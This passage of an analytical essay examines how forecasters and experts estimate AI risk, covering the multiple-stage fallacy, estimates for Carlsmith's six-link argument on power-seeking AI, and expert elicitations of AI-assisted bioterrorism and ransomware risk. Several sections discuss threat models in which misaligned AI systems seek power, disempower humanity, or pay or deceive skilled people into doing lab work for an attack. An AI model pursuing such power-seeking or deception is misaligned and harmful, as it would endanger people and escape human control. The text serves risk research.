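Some people distrust the whole method of multiplying the probabilities of each link. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, describes what he sees as a common way to make any event look improbable, which is to list several stages it must pass through, give each a moderate probability, and multiply. His main example is a forecast Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of passing the other two, while Silver's figures implied 25%. Trump won the nomination.

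The most important of the three errors Yudkowsky identifies is a failure to condition. He suspects that Silver estimated the later stages by picturing the weak candidate he then believed Trump to be, instead of a Trump who had already been winning for months. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know they should condition don't go far enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds much less than living through one. Zhao and colleagues found something very similar with swing states.

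The second error is to treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. The third is that people tend to choose middling probabilities for each stage. Multiplying enough of these brings any estimate close to zero, so someone who wants a low answer can get one by adding stages.

The chain rule holds for any number of stages, and none of these errors is a fault in the rule. If some stages are optional, the product is still correct for the route that passes through all of them, but the estimator has to add the probability of the other routes. The name "multiple-stage fallacy" is therefore slightly unfortunate, because it suggests that the error is having many stages.

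The Silver example is also weaker evidence than it looks. One surprising outcome doesn't show that 2% was foolish, and Yudkowsky accepts that a low starting figure might have been reasonable. If Silver had kept his 50% for each of the first four stages but said 74% for the last two together, his total would have risen from 1.6% to 4.6%. Poor conditioning therefore explains a factor of three, and the rest of the surprise comes from the early stages.

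Yudkowsky also criticized the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made each figure conditional on all the earlier steps going well. For instance, he thought it unlikely that running a simulated person would be too expensive, because a world that could scan frozen brains would probably have very cheap computers. But he agreed that it is really hard to think as though one had seen several surprising things happen, and that people should therefore take such predictions less seriously.

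One reader of Yudkowsky's post explained why it is so hard to estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that freezing someone and keeping them frozen would go well. If it did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, and that reason would affect almost every later step. An estimator therefore has to find the likely explanations for all the earlier successes and apply them to every remaining step.

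Kaufman still thinks that breaking an estimate into steps helps. Businesses routinely estimate how many people who see an advertisement will buy something by estimating each stage separately, which he says works much better than guessing the overall rate. But those businesses have plenty of data on each stage, which people who estimate AI risk mostly lack. Kaufman also admits to a version of the third error. His first cryonics model had so many catch-all steps for "other" problems that these alone gave a 75% chance of failure.

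The preference for middling figures can make either catastrophe or safety look unlikely, depending on which outcome the researcher breaks into steps. Someone who answers 50% to every step will give 1.6% to either a catastrophe or a safe future described in six steps. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's who reviewed Carlsmith's report, argued that survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. It therefore seems sensible to try breaking up both outcomes.

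### Superforecasters and Carlsmith's six links

Good Judgment, which provides forecasts by superforecasters, asked people outside the field to work through Carlsmith's chain. Open Philanthropy supported the work with a $231,000 contract. In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released, 21 superforecasters read the report and answered on their own. Ten were listed as having AI expertise. They then questioned one another on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added their own judgments, and everyone could revise their answers in May 2023. The figures are median answers from that time.

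| Link | Alone, September 2022 | After discussion, May 2023 | May 2023 figure as a multiple of Carlsmith's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 67.5% | 80% | 1.2 |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 85% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 50% | 58% | 1.5 |
| 4. Misaligned power-seeking does $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 25% | 0.4 |
| 5. It disempowers roughly all of humanity | 13.5% | 5% | 0.1 |
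| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% | 0.4 |
| Product of the six medians | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.04 |
| Median estimate for all six together | 0.3% | 1% | 0.2 |

The superforecasters gave the first three links a combined probability of 42%, compared with Carlsmith's 21%. Their overall estimate is lower than his because of the last three links, to which they gave a combined probability of 0.5% and he gave about 25%. They differ most on link 5, by a factor of eight.

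In May 2023 the direct estimate of 1% was about five times the product of the median estimates for each link. The multiple-stage fallacy could explain this gap, but medians can also produce one when every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three people estimate two links. One answers 10% and 90%, another 90% and 10%, and the third 10% and 10%. Their own totals are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median total is 9%. The median for each link is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. In the September 2022 round the product was higher than the median total, at 0.9% compared with 0.3%.

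Most individual superforecasters' overall estimates were close to the product of their estimates for the six links, but two were not. One forecaster's link estimates multiply to 0.007%, against an overall estimate of 5%, and the other's multiply to 0.4%, against an overall estimate of 15%. Each gave the same figure for link 5 as for their overall estimate. Perhaps they answered link 5 with their overall probability of disempowerment, without assuming that links 1 to 4 had come true. If so, multiplying their figures counts their doubts about the early links several times.

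Good Judgment separately asked the superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070 and estimate the chance that, by 2200, loss of control of AGI would cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential. Their median answer was 6%. This isn't directly comparable with the 1%, because the question assumes AGI, allows another 130 years and includes catastrophes in which one of Carlsmith's links doesn't hold. Multiplying the 6% by the 40% chance the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 yields about 2.4%, still more than ten times the product of the six links.

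That 40% is a sign of how much the wording of a premise matters. The same group gave APS systems an 80% chance by the same date. Carlsmith notes that the two figures are compatible because the definitions differ, but wonders whether they differ enough to justify so large a gap. One superforecaster answered all six questions twice, once for each of two readings of "strategically aware".

The superforecasters' answers to link 6 look like answers to two different questions. Nine of the 21 gave 95% or more, eight gave 20% or less, and four were in between. Carlsmith says he is less inclined to defer to forecasters on this link because he regards it as substantially a matter of philosophy and ethics. However, link 6 explains little of the gap between his overall estimate and theirs. If they had used his figure for it, the product of their probabilities would rise only to 0.5%, a tenth of his.

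Carlsmith became somewhat more sceptical of his own view after the exercise, but didn't move far towards the superforecasters' view. Their written arguments mostly hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how much weight to give their forecasts on questions so far beyond the ones they had proved themselves on. His position seems fair for someone who has read the arguments, although he acknowledges that good forecasters' advantage may come from weighing considerations well rather than finding new ones.

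### Why some reviewers gave low figures

Open Philanthropy had earlier asked a number of researchers for written reviews, which Carlsmith collected in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* Several of the reviewers are philosophers, including David Thorstad, Christian Tarsney and David Wallace. Others, such as Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, forecast AI. Ten of them gave figures for at least five links:

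| Reviewer | Link 1 | Link 2 | Link 3 | Link 4 | Link 5 | Link 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 2% |
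| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Soares grouped the links differently and gave an overall estimate above 77%. An anonymous computer scientist put it below 0.001%, but may have misunderstood link 6. Kokotajlo, who raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a concern, gave an overall estimate well above the 44% implied by his estimates for the individual links.

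Two reviewers, Wallace and the software engineer, both arrived at a total of 2%, yet gave link 5 probabilities of 75% and 90%. Wallace doubted that APS systems would exist by 2070, and suspected that people will need to understand an AI's goals to build such a system at all. The engineer expected early warnings to prevent serious failures. When they assumed otherwise, both thought that disempowerment would probably follow. They seem to have had little trouble reasoning from a premise they found unlikely.

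The evidence from the whole group is less clear. Among these ten reviewers, those who thought safe systems would be hard to build (link 3) also tended to think that misaligned ones would win (link 5), with a correlation of about 0.8. Link 5 already assumes that link 3 is true, so doubts about link 3 should not by themselves lower estimates for link 5. Some reviewers may have carried those doubts over anyway. But the two estimates can also reasonably go together, because someone who expects AI abilities to jump suddenly will find both links more likely. Among the 20 superforecasters who answered both questions, the correlation was only about 0.2. The samples are too small to support firm conclusions.

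Thorstad's estimate was very low because he disagreed with the argument. He wanted a better case for the claim that power would be useful to systems with many different goals, and he was sceptical that disempowerment could be permanent. Ben Garfinkel also doubted the claim about power, as well as the comparison between AI training and human evolution. These objections concern how AI systems will behave and don't depend on imagining a weak system.

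Leopold Aschenbrenner, who answered *Alignment report reviewer questions* in August 2021, relied much more on precedent. He wrote that China is already a misaligned, probably power-seeking agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, and that competition keeps it in check. His other examples were Amazon, which societies manage to restrain, and the Nazis, whom they stopped. He therefore expected the same mechanisms to restrain a misaligned AI, and put link 5 at 20%.

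Carlsmith replied with a different precedent, that of humans and chimpanzees. Humans constantly hold one another in check, and no single human has taken over the world, but chimpanzees are still at the mercy of humans as a whole. In the same way, misaligned AI systems could compete fiercely with each other while people lost any ability to compete with them. He gave the example of several powerful systems that each try to maximise clicks on a different website and cannot defeat one another.

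Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith were partly picturing different AIs. Aschenbrenner mostly had in mind one rogue system in a world full of other advanced AI that people could use against it. He thought the danger depended on either a sudden leap in one system's abilities or many systems deceiving people together for years. Carlsmith had in mind a whole population of misaligned systems that were better at science, strategy and persuasion than cooperating humans with the tools they could control. Aschenbrenner's 20% and Carlsmith's 40% are therefore not really estimates of the same link.

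Aschenbrenner's argument is also an example of how easily a reviewer can forget an earlier premise. He thought it would be fairly easy to tell one AI system to fight another, for instance by countering its hacking. Carlsmith replied in writing that, by hypothesis, the defending system might be misaligned too, and would have its own reasons to seize power. By link 5, the reviewer has already assumed that safe APS systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones. Aschenbrenner could answer that narrower defensive AIs don't need to be that safe, and he did expect such systems to be common. Whether they would be good enough is a real disagreement about technology.

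In his case for link 6, by contrast, he carefully tried to use the premise as evidence about what kind of AI had taken over. He argued that people would fight hard against a badly misaligned AI and would probably win, so an AI that has taken over is likely to be one that nobody much minded, such as a system that pursues economic growth and slightly neglects opera. For example, if half of misaligned systems are mildly misaligned and half severely, and 40% of the mild ones take over but only 5% of the severe ones, then eight out of nine takeovers are by mild systems. This was one of his two reasons for cutting link 6 to 50%. The other was that an AI's values might turn out better than ours.

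Carlsmith also asked how the premise might have come true, but he reached the opposite conclusion because he had a different view of how easily people could stop a dangerous system. He thought that if takeover happened, it would probably be because people had tried to prevent it and failed, so takeover would be little evidence that the AI's aims were good. But link 6 also assumes link 4, in which misaligned power-seeking has already done a trillion dollars of damage, so few people would still be relaxed about the system.

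## How well have biologists estimated risk under assumed AI capabilities?

Researchers have already asked biologists for probabilities under stated assumptions about AI, and a few of the answers have since been checked against what happened. These studies concern an epidemic that people cause using AI. That is a much smaller event than the disempowerment of humanity in Carlsmith's link 5, but reasoning from an AI premise is difficult in much the same ways.

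### Which parts of the risk are biology

Many of the inputs to a biological risk estimate come from outside biology. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti (2025) estimates the yearly chance that a "lone wolf" starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. A lone wolf here is one person, or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. Righetti multiplies five quantities to get the chance of an epidemic, and uses a sixth to get the expected deaths.

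| Quantity | Main evidence | Does it depend on human actors? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people with enough education and money | Statistics on degrees and wealth | Yes |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | Interviews and forecasts | Yes |
| Share who would avoid being stopped | Judgment | Yes |
| Share who would try in a given year | Past plots and other violence | Yes |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | Interviews and scientific reviews | Partly, through the choice of virus |
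| Deaths if it does | Natural epidemics | Mostly not |

A virologist's expertise is most useful for the last two rows, which depend largely on transmission and immunity. For the death toll, Righetti can draw on records of natural epidemics going back to 1600. Even so, specialists disagree about the fifth row. Righetti asked experts and superforecasters whether anyone already knows of a virus that would cause an epidemic. Their answers fell into two opposed clusters, and he gave the survey little weight.

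The fourth row, motive, is the hardest to estimate, and a virologist has no special knowledge of it. Righetti tried several reference classes. Past attempts to obtain biological weapons suggested about 0.01 attempts per million people a year, while assassination attempts on American presidents suggested about 0.1. Some answers to his survey were as high as 100, but he suspected that those people had misread the question. He settled on 0.03 for science graduates and 0.3 for people with doctorates in laboratory biology. The records are also incomplete. Public sources list about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

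Righetti then assumes that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and that it helps them write attack plans that a panel of security experts would grade as satisfactory. Under these assumptions, the number of people capable of an attack grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic grows sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. The risk grows less because biologists with doctorates account for most of the original risk, and he assumes that AI only doubles their success rate.

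He also doubled the motive figure for everyone without a doctorate in biology, because more of them may try if they know that AI makes success much more likely. Without the doubling, the yearly chance would have risen only to about 0.7% by his central figures. It is reasonable for an assumption about skill to change an estimate of motive, but a virologist and a scholar of terrorism working separately could easily miss the connection. Righetti warns that estimates that ignore such interactions may greatly understate the total risk.

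Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. Their median estimates were 0.1% a year without the AI premise and 0.6% with it, fairly close to Righetti's own, but they had read a draft of his reasoning before answering, and he acknowledges that this may have anchored them. Despite the similar medians, individual estimates varied widely, and some reviewers' 90% ranges didn't overlap at all.

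### A condition that came true early

A larger survey avoided the anchoring problem by not showing participants the researchers' own estimates. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, 78% of the experts had a doctorate and 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what language models could do by early 2026.

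| Assumption | Median expert estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders of genetic material | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' estimates were similar. The troubleshooting test, the Virology Capabilities Test, consists of questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Under the safeguards in the last row, AI companies keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against "jailbreaking" (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions), and the law requires firms that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. The experts thought these safeguards together would remove most of the added risk.

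The experts gave nearly the same risk in the second and third rows, which is odd because an AI that enabled half of all non-experts to make a virus would have changed the world far more than one that did well on a test. The two estimates don't strictly contradict each other, because neither assumption implies the other. But they suggest that many experts were responding to a general idea of dangerous AI, with little regard for the details of each premise.

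The experts also estimated when AI would reach these levels, and most were clearly wrong to expect this between 2030 and 2040. The researchers, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team on the troubleshooting test by April 2025. AI had probably also passed a second threshold, on long written questions about biological threats. The superforecasters made the same mistake about timing. The speed of AI progress is outside the biologists' field, and the matching proposal would have given that question to machine learning researchers.

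The early arrival means that an assessor will be able to score this conditional estimate, but the outcome will provide very little evidence. If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, that will favour the 0.3% estimate over the 1.5% one by a factor of only about 1.01. A single epidemic would favour the 1.5% estimate by a factor of five.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Researchers can test much sooner whether AI helps an untrained person do the laboratory work, which is a smaller part of the chain. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest public trial of this kind between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on tasks that model the steps of building a virus.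 Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Neither group received any instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI.

Five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three of the trial's core tasks, as did four of the 77 who also had AI (5.2%).

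With so few successes, the result can't exclude a fairly large effect in either direction. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rate they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting an AI effect that doubled the odds of success. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

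Other measures also suggest a modest benefit from AI. Of the people with AI, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, and the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Yet people in both groups named YouTube their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think it was less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

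### What the forecasters expected

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts that 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists made before the trial's results were known. The trial's designers also made their own assumptions when they decided how many participants to recruit.

| Median forecast of success at all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
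|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Designers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters were the most accurate, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. This order counts slightly against the matching proposal, since the people who knew most about the laboratory work made the worst forecasts of it. But the groups were small, and none of the differences between them that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant at the 0.05 level. The closest was the difference between virologists and everyone else in forecasting the AI group's results (p = 0.065). The differences between superforecasters and all the domain specialists had p-values of 0.24 for the AI group and 0.73 for the internet group. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters,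 the three groups kept the same order more than 75% of the time. The forecasts were also checked against only one trial, in which a forecaster who usually guesses too low would have looked accurate.

The trial's results are also subject to chance. In the internet group, 5 of 76 people succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 15%, so the overall forecast of 12% may not have been bad. In the AI group, 4 of 77 succeeded, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 13%, so even the superforecasters' forecast of 16% looks too high. The virologists' forecasts are far outside both ranges.

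The virologists seem to have erred mainly by overestimating how well novices would do without AI, which was the part of the question with no AI premise. Their median forecasts imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, close to the 1.4 that Hong and colleagues later estimated for a typical task. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. A ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individuals thought. Virologists rarely see untrained people working alone, so they may have had in mind the students they usually teach, who have someone to correct them.

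### How the results changed the risk estimates

Parry and colleagues also asked for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. The 15 people who forecast the trial most accurately had a slightly lower median of 0.18%.

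Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates of what novices could achieve fell by much more. That difference is sensible if laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles, as the forecasters seem to have assumed.

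They also said how they would respond if the trial were repeated with newer models. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak would be 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. If such a trial takes place, an assessor can compare these answers with the forecasters' new estimates. The forecasters' answers were also much closer together on the second survey. They may have learned something from the trial, but people who have just read each other's estimates tend to converge whether or not the estimates have improved.

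Most forecasters did not expect a large effect soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030.

### Newer evidence

Later work gives some reason to think those forecasts were too low. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the Active Site participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one task, in which participants make a decision on a computer before doing any work by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this decision right, of whom only 12 finished the task, so a lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle. According to the notebooks, however, only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate after a correct decision from 21% to 41%.

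The AI models had often given wrong advice at this step. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and are much better at handling poorly written requests. The 41% figure is probably too high for novices in general, because the people who got the first decision right may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But some of the apparent limits of novices were due to faults in the models, which developers can fix.

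Studies that involve only computer work have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices answered difficult biology questions with or without AI, and those with AI were about four times as accurate. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time. The AI models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all they could from the models.

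The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) finds the same contrast across the field, with AI having stronger effects on digital analysis than on physical laboratory work. It also describes older attack-planning studies by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND, neither of which found a statistically significant benefit from the models of the time.

Specialists disagree about how reassuring the laboratory results are. Many regard tacit knowledge, the hands-on know-how that people pick up through practice, as a barrier that AI advice can't easily remove. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue from their own and their colleagues' laboratory experience, not from a trial, that biosecurity professionals rely too much on this barrier because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. The Active Site results partly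 support their argument. Novices did better than expected at growing cells, a task that supposedly depends on tacit knowledge, but much worse than expected at the other two core tasks.

### From 1.5% back to 0.3%

Parry and colleagues don't compare their panel's estimate with the earlier survey's, but the two don't fit well together. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the median expert put the 2028 risk at 1.5% if AI matched a top team on the troubleshooting test. After AI did so, the later panel still gave a median of 0.3%, the same as the earlier experts' estimate without any assumption about AI.

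The two estimates may be consistent. They came from different panels, and superforecasters made up a larger share of the second. Its members may not have known about the test result, or may have expected safeguards to contain the risk. Estimates this small also vary so widely between individuals that replacing a few people could shift the median a lot. The later question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage but killed fewer people. That makes the figures harder to compare, although by itself it should have raised the later one.

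Doubts about the test seem to be the most interesting explanation. An expert who thought in early 2025 that AI was at least five years from matching top virologists would naturally picture an AI that was also highly advanced in other ways. When asked to suppose that AI had matched them by early 2026, the expert may have estimated the risk from a general leap in AI. In fact, o3 passed the test, and it was one of the models that the Active Site participants could use. Access to those models did not raise the share who completed all three core tasks. Someone who had seen how o3 performed in ordinary use might well think that the test measured less than its name suggests.

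This would be the opposite of the error that Zhao and colleagues found among students, who changed their estimates much less when they supposed an election result than when they learned it. Here the people who supposed the test result changed their estimates a lot, while a different group, who answered after it had happened, seems not to have changed theirs at all. The surveys' format may have contributed, because many people who are given 13 scenarios and asked for a new risk estimate under each will assume that the estimate is supposed to change.

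The panels' estimates agree much more closely when the premise describes what people can do. The earlier panel's median was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and the later panel's was 1.3% if half of the trial's participants succeeded at the core tasks. The questions differ in their details, and the similar medians could be a coincidence. Still, biologists plausibly find it easier to reason from a number of newly capable people than from an AI model's test score. To use the score, they first have to guess what it means for laboratory work, which nobody had measured when the earlier panel answered.

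### If the AI chose the goal

In all of these premises, AI is a tool. If the AI itself chose the goal, the evidence for several rows of Righetti's model would no longer apply.

The motive row would lose nearly all its evidence, because assassinations and past terrorist plots show how often humans decide to kill. The first row would also need rethinking. Righetti multiplies a very large number of people by the tiny chance that each will try, which works because people decide mostly independently. Many copies of the same AI system would probably decide alike, so either almost none or a great many would try, and an average rate per system would hide this.

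Trials with novices don't measure the skill of an AI actor very well either. Zhang and colleagues' novices often did worse than the models they were consulting, which suggests that such trials understate what an AI could work out for itself. An AI without a body would still need people or machines to do the physical work, but it might pay or deceive people who are already skilled, in which case the success rate of untrained undergraduates would hardly matter. Someone who studies fraud or policing would need to judge whether those people would notice what they were helping with and report it.

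The last two rows hold up best, though not completely. Righetti's central figure of 2.5 million deaths assumes an attacker with limited choices. He raises it to 10 million, with a range extending to 100 million, in a scenario where AI also helps find new viruses. A highly capable AI that wanted as many deaths as possible might kill more people than that, while one that only wanted to threaten people might never release anything.

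Righetti's reviewers and the two larger panels were asked only about epidemics that humans cause, so they didn't have to consider an AI with aims of its own. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament covered both AI and biological risk, but *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes how it treated them as separate causes of catastrophe, and an epidemic started by an AI could belong under either. A survey could avoid this problem by asking biologists to suppose that a virus with certain properties is already spreading, without saying who or what released it. Biologists could answer largely from what they already know about epidemics, and someone else could estimate the chance that an AI would release such a virus.

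## How well have security specialists estimated risk from AI attackers?

Security specialists may seem better prepared than biologists for an AI with aims of its own, because they already study opponents who choose their own targets. They often analyse a threat in terms of intent (a reason to attack the target), capability (the skill and resources to succeed) and opportunity (a way in, such as a stolen password or a software flaw).

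Specialists can estimate opportunity mostly by studying the defender. For example, a company can look for flaws in its own software without knowing who might exploit them. Estimates of intent and capability depend much more on what past attackers were like. Most criminals want money, so they pick victims who can pay. Many fear arrest and avoid targets that would attract a large police response. Fatigue and the need for accomplices, who may cheat them or talk to the police, limit how many attacks they can run at once.

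In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) model nine types of cyberattack, specifying an attacker, a target and a method for each. They considered adding intent but decided that an analyst can infer it from the attacker and the method. This works well for a gang that locks a company's files, because such gangs nearly always want a ransom. If an AI system locked the same files, the method would reveal much less about the reason.

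Human habits affect all four quantities that Murray and colleagues multiply to get the expected damage per year. The number of attackers depends on how many people think the crime is worth the risk, and the number of attempts depends on how much time and money they have. The damage depends partly on the ransom, which a sensible gang sets at a level the victim can afford. The chance of success probably depends least on who the attacker is, because the target's defences are the same for everyone. If the attacker is an AI, it is unclear even how to count attackers, since a thousand cooperating copies of one system could count as one attacker or a thousand.

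### A criminal group with a better AI model

SaferAI's published estimates all concern AI as a tool. In the pilot study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to estimate the chance that one step of an attack would succeed. In the scenario, a criminal group has already used targeted emails to get into a large American company's systems and now tries to create malware with a language model's help.

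The researchers based the AI premise on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. They chose five, which had taken the fastest human team between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each puzzle, they told the experts to assume it was the hardest one the model could solve. They also gave the experts a baseline chance of 25% for a group without AI, an estimate professional forecasters had made in another study. The experts thought that the models of the time would raise the chance to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve all 40 puzzles would raise it to 40–65%.

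Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two experts' responses because they had misread the question, leaving five people's answers for the harder puzzles. The experts had only 15 minutes per puzzle. Some said afterwards that they had felt drawn to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

The experts behind the 40–65% range worked in two groups, whose estimates differed. For the second-hardest puzzle, the average final estimate was 58% in the first group and 33% in the second. The first group reasoned that many criminal gangs have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve such puzzles would help them a lot. The second group thought that the puzzles were too tidy to show much about real malware, which involves many connected problems, and that few people know how to get the best results from a language model.

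Discussion widened this gap. Beforehand, the two groups' averages were 52% and 34%. One expert in the first group then went from 40% to 55%, close to the 60% that the other two settled on. If all five had talked together, they might have converged on either view, which would have made their estimates look much more certain than they were.

The two groups mainly disagreed about what a puzzle score implies for practical work, much as biologists had to guess what a troubleshooting test implied for laboratory work. Murray and colleagues suggest that the greatest uncertainty about AI risk may be about which measurements matter, rather than a lack of measurements. Some of the confusion was easier to fix, because a more detailed premise would have answered experts' questions about how good the company's defences were, how long the gang had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time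 or only once.

The estimates would be hard to check even now that AI has improved. Murray and colleagues report that GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved between 55% and 60% in autumn 2025. But criminal groups don't announce their failed attempts to write malware, so nobody knows what share of attempts succeed, and even the 25% baseline was a forecast.

### Nine experts and a ransomware gang

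Experts had to do much more in SaferAI's December 2025 study. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one of the nine types of attack, in which a gang at the middle level of a five-level skill scale holds a small company's data to ransom.

Both studies followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a form of the Delphi method in which experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then revise them. In the December study, experts also chose their own lowest and highest plausible values, which is supposed to reduce common errors in judging one's own certainty. Superforecasters led the discussion in an online workshop to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and the experts didn't have to agree. The researchers then turned each expert's final answers into probability distributions and combined them by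 simulation.

The ransomware model had ten parts, and the experts considered five levels of AI ability for each, so one expert could face 50 sets of estimates. This took weeks or months, but it made the AI premise much clearer, because everyone estimated each part for an AI of the same stated ability. Each run of the simulation also drew all its figures from a single expert, so it never combined one person's idea of a weak AI with another's idea of a strong one. This requires every expert to answer every question, so it would not work if each part went to a different discipline.

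The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about the probability that a step would succeed. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the assumed AI became more capable, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same.

Experts' estimates of total damage can differ mainly because they disagree about quantities such as the number of attackers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 gangs each make five attempts a year, succeed 10% of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises the success rate to 15%, the expected damage rises to $15 million. If one expert thinks AI will also double the number of gangs and another thinks it will increase it tenfold, their estimates are $30 million and $150 million.

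The study gives only weak support for the idea that security specialists understand attackers' skill better than their motives. The number of attackers depends on how many people want to attack, but Murray and colleagues point out that experts have more room to disagree about that number than about a probability, which can't exceed 1. Experts' estimates of the damage per attack also varied widely, though motive has only a small effect on damage.

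Some answers were odd. One expert's estimate of a quantity with AI was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's average, as people arguably should when informed colleagues disagree with them. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts.

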